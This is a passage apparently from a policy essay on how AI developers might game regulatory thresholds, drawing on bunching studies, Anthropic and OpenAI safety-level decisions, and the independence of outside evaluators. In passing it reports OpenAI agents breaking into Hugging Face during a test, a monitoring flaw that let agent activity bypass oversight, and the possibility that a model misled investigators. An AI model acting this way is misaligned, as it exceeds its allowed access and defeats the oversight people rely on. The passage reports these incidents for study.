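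The Commission published its final guidelines less than four weeks later, on 18 July (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025), and kept the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Microsoft's paper is ordinary lobbying and is not evidence that the company has manipulated a test. But the word "optional" in it is important, because a provider that could choose whether compute or capability decided its case would have two chances to stay out of the systemic-risk class.

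### Counting the company instead of the model

California's SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies towards its $500 million threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by moving a model into a small subsidiary. Few businesses would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory funded by investors can build a very capable model before it sells anything.

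*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes making the company the main target of regulation, with a trigger such as its total spending on AI research and development. A company above that level would have duties for its whole operation, so it would gain nothing by keeping one model just below a compute threshold or training a small model from a secret large one. However, the regulation would not cover a dangerous model from a company below that level.

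Companies can also relabel spending. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a tax cut for firms that spent more than a set share of their sales on research. They estimate that about 24% of the research spending that firms reported was relabeled from other expenses. An AI company trying to stay below a spending threshold could do the reverse and book research as product support. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend that authorities be able to change the metric a threshold uses as well as its value.

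### How economists detect bunching

People who avoid a limit tend to leave evidence in the data. The following example, with invented figures for a rule that applies from 50 employees, shows roughly how economists look for it.

1. They count the firms of each size and set aside those close to the limit.
2. They fit a smooth curve to the remaining firms. Suppose it predicts 800 firms with 45 to 49 employees and 650 with 50 to 54.
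3. They compare the prediction with the real numbers. If there are 950 firms in the first group and 480 in the second, 150 more than expected are just below the limit and 170 fewer are just above it.
4. They check whether chance could explain the difference. A count of about 800 would normally vary by about 28 (its square root), so an excess of 150 is more than five times the usual variation.

The method assumes that without the rule the numbers would have changed smoothly from one size to the next. This assumption can fail even if no one is avoiding the rule, because people tend to report round numbers and other laws may start to apply at the same size. Data from before the rule, or from a country without it, can help rule out these explanations.

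McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, developed a formal test for a jump at the limit. It estimates the density, which is how tightly packed the cases are, separately from each side, and takes the difference between the logarithms:

θ = ln(density just above) − ln(density just below)

If there is no jump, θ should be close to zero. If the cases are half as dense just above the limit as just below, θ is about −0.69. The test then compares θ with its standard error, which in the usual version is roughly

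√(4.8 × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂))

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of cases within the chosen distance on each side. A jump shows that something happens at the limit, but not whether people changed the quantity itself or only the figure they reported.

### French firms with 49 employees

French firms with 50 or more employees have to set up a works council, follow stricter rules on mass redundancies and meet several other obligations. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) examined data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. From this distribution, they estimated that the obligations cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

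Some of the firms did stay small. Those just below the limit were unusually productive for their size, as expected of firms that could have grown but chose not to. Others probably just underreported their headcount. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) compared tax records, in which firms stated their own headcount, with payroll records of individual employees, and found a much smaller break at 50 in the payroll records. If much of the pile-up is misreporting, fewer firms held back from hiring than the tax records suggest, and the estimated loss to the economy may be too high.

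### Colombian poverty scores

In Colombia, a household's score on a poverty survey decided whether it could get subsidised health insurance and other benefits. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with poorer households scoring lower, and the main cut-off was 47. Municipal officials carried out the interviews.

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examined scores from 1994 to 2003. In the early years, the distribution was smooth around the cut-off. After local officials received the scoring formula in 1997, scores piled up sharply just below the cut-off. The pile-up was larger in municipalities with closely contested mayoral elections, where politicians had more to gain from handing out benefits. Camacho and Conover estimate that roughly 3 million people received lower scores than they should have.

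This was almost entirely misreporting. Households don't become poor enough to score 46 when an official learns the formula, and in some places many families had identical answers recorded in the same month. The people who recorded the answers also gained from the results, as a developer does when it runs its own tests. A developer that knows the scoring rule can likewise work out exactly how much lower a result has to be to stay below the threshold.

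### Japanese cars and American liver patients

In Japan, fuel-economy targets depended on a car's weight and became less strict with each heavier weight class. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that cars clustered just above the class boundaries. They estimate that carmakers made about 10% of cars heavier because of the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms.

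The cars really did weigh more, so the carmakers didn't have to misreport anything. But heavier cars use more fuel and do more damage in a collision, so the carmakers met an easier target by making their product worse. An AI developer that skipped safety training to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP would similarly make its model worse while reporting an accurate compute figure.

Until March 2002, American liver transplant centres could move a patient up the waiting list by putting them in intensive care, even if the patient's condition had not changed. Patients in intensive care ranked higher because being there was supposed to indicate severe illness. A reform then replaced this criterion with a score based on laboratory results. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, found that after the reform, the use of intensive care fell most where several centres competed for livers.

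Patients' health is unlikely to have improved abruptly that month, especially in the areas with the most competition, so some of the earlier stays were probably meant to improve patients' places on the list. A hospital inspector would have found those patients in intensive care, as recorded, but being there had become a less reliable sign of how ill they were. Because intensive care is a category rather than a quantity, Snyder could not look for bunching and relied on the change in the rules instead.

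### What bunching could show about AI

A density test works poorly with so few AI models. Suppose a regulator finds 800 firms just below a limit and 400 just above it. If these counts reflect the densities, θ is −0.69 with a standard error of 0.13, so the jump is about five standard errors from zero. With eight AI models below and four above, θ is the same but the standard error is 1.3, and chance could easily explain the difference. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. There are more now, but far fewer than there are French firms.

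The training compute of models is also unlikely to follow a smooth distribution. Companies release models in families of a few sizes, and the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so a cluster below 10²⁵ FLOP might reflect what a typical budget could buy at the time.

Outside researchers mostly have to estimate compute, which makes it harder to see whether models cluster just below a limit. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵. Test scores are even less suitable for finding such clusters, because developers use different suites and thresholds and leave many results unpublished. xAI's nine published scores on the MASK honesty test, for which it set a 50% limit, come closest to a usable series, but xAI changed the test partway through.

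The AI Office could do better than outsiders, but it would need figures for models just below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as well as notifications, which are required only for models above it. The draft Code that Microsoft commented on expected providers to disclose training compute to the AI Office or national authorities, but not to the companies that modify their models.

With so few models, the AI Office might learn more from examining individual ones. French firms just below 50 employees were unusually productive for their size, and an AI model just below the compute threshold might likewise be unusually capable for its compute. Its developer might have better methods or have reused a larger model, and the training records should show which. Planning documents could also show whether the developer cut a training run from, say, 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 9.8 × 10²⁴ after learning where the threshold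 was. If it did, and the lower figure is accurate, the reduction in compute was real, but the AI Office would still have to test the model to find out whether it was also less dangerous.

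## Choosing evaluations to cross a threshold

A developer can also gain from a high score. Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stricter safeguards to models without showing that the models needed them, and OpenAI has announced that one model reached the top level on its scale for hacking ability. Some possible motives for these decisions are as self-interested as the motives for avoiding a threshold.

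### Why a developer might want a high result

The simplest motive for choosing evaluations that put a model over a threshold is caution. Suppose a developer can't tell whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Unnecessary safeguards would inconvenience some customers, but people may die if the model is dangerous and has no safeguards.

Accepting the duties can also be cheaper than proving that they don't apply. A developer that wants to avoid them needs rule-out evaluations, which are tests meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Let E be the cost of those tests, s the chance that they clear the model, and C the cost of the duties. Testing saves sC on average, so accepting the duties untested is cheaper if

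E > sC

Suppose the duties cost €20 million and the tests to show that a model is below the threshold cost €8 million. If the tests have a 60% chance of success, they are worth running, because they avoid €12 million in duties on average. At 30%, they avoid only €6 million, which is less than they cost. As models approach the threshold, showing that they are below it takes more work and is less likely to succeed. A developer that only wanted to save money might therefore start treating its models as over the threshold at about the same point as a cautious developer would.

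Publicity is a less flattering motive for choosing evaluations that put a model over a threshold. A model that can break into well-defended networks is probably also very good at programming, so a developer who warns about the first ability is also advertising the second.

Classifying a model as dangerous also gives its developer a respectable reason to choose who can use it. The developer could withhold the model from competitors, or sell the full version only to vetted companies at a higher price.

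Large developers may benefit if costly safeguards become standard. Safeguards that cost €20 million a year take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns €10 billion, but 20% at one that earns €100 million. However, a company's decision about its own model doesn't bind its rivals, so this is a reason to cross a threshold only if the company expects legislators or customers to demand the same safeguards from everyone.

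Crossing some thresholds brings a benefit instead of a duty. For example, a government could reserve secure data centres or defence contracts for developers whose models pass a capability test. Developers would then have a reason to choose tests that their models do well on.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The threshold for these safeguards concerned models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

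After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next frontier model stronger protection even if it had not yet found that the model needed it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company did this because it wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use.

The test results were mixed. Anthropic published them in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards.

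| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with planning a biological weapon | Up to 2.8× is acceptable; 5× or more adds significant risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% indicates it | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2, within five attempts | Same as task 1 | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | 17 questions |
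| DNA designs that evade screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

For the planning test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The ratio of about 2.5× was within the limit Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. That seems reasonable with groups this small, because the ratio would have been almost 2.9× if the first group had averaged 22%.

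Anthropic therefore assumed that the model had crossed the threshold. Only one result in the table, for the first virology task, was clearly on the dangerous side, and all the participants in the planning trial made critical errors. Ho and Berg of the research institute Epoch AI asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion, and whether tests like these measure the risk of amateurs developing bioweapons. Anthropic itself considers written plans a weak proxy for real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill.

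Anthropic did not always treat an unclear result as crossing the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, but the company judged it below the threshold, mainly because it did clearly worse than Opus 4 elsewhere.

The safeguards for Opus 4 included classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate work, though vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic said it might return to the older safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

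### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as "high" risk in biology, the level for systems that can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this.

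The results were mixed here too. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the system did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert. On ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Outside experts were impressed by its knowledge but found errors that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

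OpenAI argued mainly from the trend across its models. Earlier ones had already been close to the threshold, and it believed that several minor improvements could together take a model across. This reasoning lets a developer act even when no single improvement looks large enough to justify it. But the developer is then inferring the crossing from a series of models. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary label in August 2025, again without definitive evidence.

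OpenAI had stronger evidence with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had set thresholds on three hacking benchmarks, and this was its first model to pass all three. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attack scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, and the two did about equally well on the other two benchmarks.

OpenAI considers passing all three benchmarks necessary but not sufficient for "high" capability, because the simulated networks lack the active defences of a well-protected target. It treated the results as warning signs and assumed that the model had crossed the threshold. An outside test supports OpenAI's caution about what the benchmarks show. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model completed none of the scenarios in a more demanding benchmark, and describes the "high" label as "a conservative deployment posture".

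OpenAI's scoring rule also makes passing easier. A model passes a network scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). This rule makes sense for a rule-out evaluation, since an attacker can keep trying. But passing would be weak evidence that a model can carry out these attacks reliably, for the same reason that a single high score can cause a false trigger.

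### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a model measured as crossing a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule this out. OpenAI kept testing, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold.

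Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Under the direction of experts, it then broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

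These results are direct evidence of the ability that the threshold describes. OpenAI did not have such direct evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex. Deciding whether the threshold has been met still takes some judgement, because it refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI's announcement describes success against one browser and one operating system.

### Assuming one threshold and ruling out the next

Anthropic now distinguishes between two levels of chemical and biological capability, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. It wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than the earlier Mythos 5, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8. Anthropic later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too.

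If Anthropic treats a model as CB-1, it doesn't have to prove that the model falls below that level, but it still has to show that the model is below CB-2. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence that a related model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is below CB-2. It found that most of the case rested on sessions in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model, and the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or reliable technical guidance. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

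A developer that volunteers for one set of safeguards may therefore still want a low score on evaluations for the next level, where the safeguards are more demanding, so its caution about CB-1 is not evidence that it tested thoroughly for CB-2.

### Leicht's argument about striking results

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming evaluation results often help the developers that publish them, because evidence that a model could be dangerous is also evidence that it is capable. Developers can amplify such findings by choosing which evaluators get access to a model and which results to feature in a system card.

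Evaluators have their own reasons to look for dramatic results, because journalists and social media reward findings that a model can do something frightening. Leicht observes that such behaviour makes almost as good a headline if it happens 1% of the time as if it happens 50% of the time. This favours testing what a model can be made to do over testing what it usually does, although tests of usual behaviour may be more useful for judging how often the model would misbehave.

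The same finding can support opposite political arguments. If a model schemes against its users when testers instruct it to pursue a goal above all else, people who worry about scheming will see proof that models can scheme, while sceptics will attribute the behaviour to the instruction. Leicht calls this the rabbit-duck problem, after the drawing that people can see as either animal. He also warns that many evaluation organisations share funders with policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, which lets opponents dismiss the results as self-interested.

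Leicht worries most that people will get used to ignoring the tests. If a concerning result has no effect on a release and nothing bad happens, opponents of regulation can cite the case when the next warning comes. He thinks evaluations should end in a clear recommendation, such as not releasing the model or releasing it with limits, so that others can later check whether the warning was justified.

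OpenAI's announcements fit part of this argument. On the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out, chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), although OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was not certain the model had reached that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra opens by describing it as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed and the first to reach the "critical" level.

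Journalists can also report a precaution as a finding, even when the developer has not presented it as one. Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT agent's "high" label meant the model can give novices meaningful help with biological or chemical threats, but OpenAI had said it could not establish this.

One reply to Leicht is that these labels now cost money. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also block legitimate tasks unrelated to security. Such interruptions will frustrate customers who pay for an AI system to work unattended for hours. If OpenAI had only wanted attention, it could have published the benchmark scores without the label.

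This reply weakens the publicity explanation but doesn't refute it. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the lost revenue, and the model's other abilities remained on sale. Some of the delay also resulted from an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and Astra's possible "critical" level as reasons for strengthening safeguards, so one can't attribute the whole cost of the pause in training to the label. A company might also accept a few weeks of lower sales to gain a lasting reputation as the technical leader.

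### Carmakers that reported higher emissions

Carmakers normally want low emissions figures, but they had a reason to want high ones when the EU changed its laboratory test. The EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 limits as percentage cuts from average 2021 emissions under the new test. A higher starting figure would make the same percentage cut easier to achieve. Until 2020, compliance still depended on values for the old test, so a high result on the new one did not by itself lead to a fine.

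In July 2018, the European Commission reported that the values carmakers declared under the new test were on average 4.5% higher than the measured ones, and as much as 13% higher. It also found signs that some cars had started the test with a depleted battery or run it with the stop-start system switched off, both of which increase fuel consumption.

If the starting figure is 4.5% too high, a required cut of 15% becomes a real cut of about 11%, since 0.85 × 1.045 ≈ 0.89. If it is 13% too high, the real cut is only about 4%.

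Carmakers may have had an innocent reason for declaring values that differed from the measured ones. Authorities later check whether cars from the factory match the declared figure, so a carmaker might add a margin to be safe. But a safety margin doesn't explain the depleted batteries, which raised the measured values themselves. The EU then based the starting point on measured values and tightened the test conditions.

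AI developers could similarly gain from a high starting point, because they often compare a new model with an earlier one, as xAI did with Grok Code Fast 1 and Anthropic did with Opus 5. If a developer overstates the danger of one model and releases it with safeguards, the next model seems to add less danger. There is no public evidence that either company did this, but a regulator could prevent it by retesting the earlier and new models under the same conditions.

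### Orphan drugs and narrow patient groups

Drug companies compete for orphan drug status, which a drug can get in the United States if it treats a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people there. The company gets tax credits for clinical trials, and once the FDA approves the drug, it will not approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease for seven years. Congress wanted companies to develop treatments that would otherwise have too few buyers to be profitable.

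The number of patients depends on how the company defines the disease, and critics call dividing a disease to get below the limit "salami slicing." Suppose 600,000 people have a certain cancer, and researchers can divide it into four genetic types with 150,000 patients each. The cancer as a whole is too common, but each type would be below the limit.

A narrow patient group can also be medically justified, since some drugs work only in patients with a particular mutation. The FDA therefore accepts a subset of patients with a common disease only if some property of the drug, such as its toxicity or the way it works, makes it unsuitable for the remaining patients. This rule lets the agency judge how the company defined the group without having to prove why the company chose that definition.

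Kaiser Health News reported in 2017 that more than 70 of about 450 orphan drugs had first been approved for common conditions. The companies that made them benefited from a scheme meant for neglected diseases, but they didn't necessarily define the patient groups artificially, because a drug for a common disease may also help people with a rare one.

If a government offered benefits to developers of leading AI models, developers could use the same method. A company whose model ranks tenth in biology might rank first in one kind of protein design and ask to be judged on that. Under the FDA's approach, the government would ask for a technical reason to treat protein design as a separate field.

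### Telling caution from advantage-seeking

Public statements are useful to check first because a cautious developer has no reason to hide its uncertainty. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, acknowledged that the company was not sure Opus 4 posed a severe risk, which matches its technical report. Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex was more definite than OpenAI's system card, as one would expect if the company were seeking publicity, but he may also just have shortened a complicated message.

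Access rules can show whether a developer is using the label to sell selectively. OpenAI gave logged-in users GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities by default and asked for proof of identity only from those who often used the riskier ones. This doesn't look like an attempt to make the product exclusive. Suspicion would be more reasonable if a developer charged vetted customers a large premium, or admitted big clients while turning away qualified security researchers.

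A developer's behavior after the release is harder to interpret. A cautious developer should want to find out whether the safeguards are necessary, and OpenAI did resolve its uncertainty about Astra within a month. But a developer may keep a precautionary label for years because further tests are expensive, or because newer models have made the question irrelevant.

The best evidence that a developer is acting out of caution is probably that it acts on uncertainty consistently across risks, even where the label brings no attention and the safeguards are expensive. OpenAI applied safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex for cybersecurity but not for autonomy, which is consistent only if it had stronger evidence against the autonomy risk than against the cybersecurity risk.

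## Choosing the evaluator

AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators, pay for the work and give access to the model. A regulator that requires an outside evaluator may therefore not avoid all the problems of self-testing, even though the evaluator has no model to sell and no regulatory duties to escape.

### How a developer can influence an outside evaluator

Suppose a developer wants its model to stay below a threshold for hacking ability, and asks three evaluators how they would test the model. The first would allow 50 attempts at each task, the second would allow 10, and the third would allow only one. If the developer hires the third, it has influenced the result without changing the tests themselves, and the evaluator may sincerely believe that one attempt is enough.

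A developer that hires the first evaluator can still limit the scope to attacks on websites when the model is best at attacking company networks. It can allow five days for work that needs five weeks, or supply an earlier version of the model. It can also insist on a contract that lets it decide who sees the report.

An evaluator may soften its findings without being asked. Suppose it earns €2 million a year from a developer and expects a 90% chance of keeping the contract after a reassuring report, but only 60% after an alarming one. The alarming report then reduces its expected income next year by €600,000. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Unpaid evaluators face this pressure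 too, because they can't test unreleased models if they lose access to them.

### Rating shopping

Finance has long had this conflict of interest, because a company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates its safety. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled issuers that can see several ratings and publish only the best. Every agency in the model makes an unbiased estimate, but the published ratings are too high because issuers select them.

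The bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. They give similar ratings to a simple bond, so the issuer gains little by shopping around. Their honest opinions of a complex security vary more. The better of two ratings is on average about 0.6 points too high if the agencies' errors have a standard deviation of one point, and 2.8 points too high if the standard deviation is five points.

More competition makes this worse, because the issuer has more ratings to choose from. With five agencies instead of two, the average bias on the complex security rises from 2.8 to 5.8 points. Skreta and Veldkamp found that having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but might also destroy the market for ratings.

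Competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether an AI model had crossed a threshold, as they could about how to rate a complex security. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, varied widely depending on how METR treated cheating.

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied Fitch's growth from a small agency into a serious rival to Standard & Poor's and Moody's. In industries where Fitch grew more, the two older agencies issued higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. One explanation is that an agency has less reason to protect its reputation if competition reduces what that reputation will earn.

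Those agencies may have lowered their own standards. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) call this catering, as opposed to shopping, in which issuers pick the best of several honest ratings. Their study, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, examined collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts. Securities with top ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those with a single top rating. If issuers had only been shopping, the securities with one top rating should have been riskier, because the missing agency might have been less favourable. The agencies also raised ratings above what their own models implied when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

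Requiring AI developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would expose shopping but do little about catering, because all the evaluators might have softened their findings. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. There is no evidence yet on AI evaluators comparable to that on rating agencies. Several evaluators are non-profits with a mission to reduce AI risk, which should make them less willing than a rating agency to please a customer.

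### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing these incentives works comes from Gujarat, India. The state required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit by an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment on this system with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

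They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The control group kept the usual system. For the other group they made four changes:

1. The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so plants could not reward or punish them.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon after the auditors' visits.
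4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that the true share was 59%. About half of all plants therefore broke the limit while holding a report that said they complied. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests that people were writing down whatever number would pass.

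Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the firms' skill or character.

The plants with the new audits also polluted less. In a separate survey at the end of the experiment, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other group. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations.

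The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little if nobody had checked the readings, and it also depended on a regulator that could act on the reports.

### Who selects AI evaluators

Most of the arrangements that governments and companies made in 2026 leave the selection to the developer.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Status in late 2026 |
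|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The developer | State law |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, while the state decides who qualifies | State law, not yet fully implemented |
| California governor's report | The state, if legislators adopt the idea | Recommendation |
| White House accord | The developer | Voluntary promise |
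| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI | Pilot agreements |
| New York's testing programme | The state | Launched |

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An early draft would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if one of these organisations had certified their model, which would have made a lenient certifier valuable to developers. The legislature dropped that provision. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. The two laws could exclude incompetent or compromised evaluators, but a developer could still look for the most lenient one that qualifies.

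A California state report goes further by recommending mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report, which Governor Newsom released in November, draws on advice from four experts he convened. Under its proposals, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence. The state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, which is closer to the Gujarat experiment than any of the other arrangements.

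Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The developer also writes the framework. If the framework commits the developer to an "overall judgment" instead of a score, as xAI's now does, even a strict auditor may find little to object to. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to meet a legal requirement.

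The EU is working out how to judge whether evaluators are independent. In July 2026, the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a scoring system for external evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The scoring system covers evaluators that providers engage themselves, so it has to specify how much a company can pay an evaluator before the evaluator no longer counts as independent.

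A strict standard could also leave developers with nobody to hire, and the Code lets a company do without an outside evaluator if it can't find a qualified one. The think tank interface proposed allowing this only after a four-week search. The AI Office would need to check the terms offered as well as the length of the search, since a low fee or a harsh confidentiality clause could make every qualified evaluator refuse.

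In the White House accord, six companies promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency that quotes the White House. An auditor hired before those standards are due may at first have little to check the company against.

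### Who pays

Some evaluations cost more than a small non-profit can afford. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, investigators from METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse the attack. OpenAI supplied the credits free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and the investigators used an OpenAI model closely related to the one under investigation. They could not rule out that the model they used had misled them.

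Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. This body would work like the central fund in Gujarat, where auditors' fees did not depend on pleasing the plants they audited.

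How a government raises the money also affects how much testing takes place. The California report suggests a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, which would help fund a public computing service. A 10% surcharge would add €200,000 to the price of a €2 million audit, and a company could avoid it by not commissioning the audit. Unless the government fixes the amount of testing, it would do better to charge developers according to their revenue or training compute, so that the charge doesn't depend on how much auditing they buy.

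### Who sets the scope and grants access

Most outside evaluators of AI have tested models through the same kind of access that customers have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that even the best third-party assessments make little use of non-public information, which auditors in more established industries rely on heavily. An evaluator without this information can't learn which tests the developer dropped or whether it held back a better version of the model.

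Embedded assessments are meant to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first one, in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely, a flaw that a tester who could only send questions to the model would not have found.

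The Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI had much tighter limits. The investigators had six days on site, could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's team will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot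 with OpenAI*). METR will assess alignment and monitoring. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), so its role is closer to a supplier's than an auditor's.

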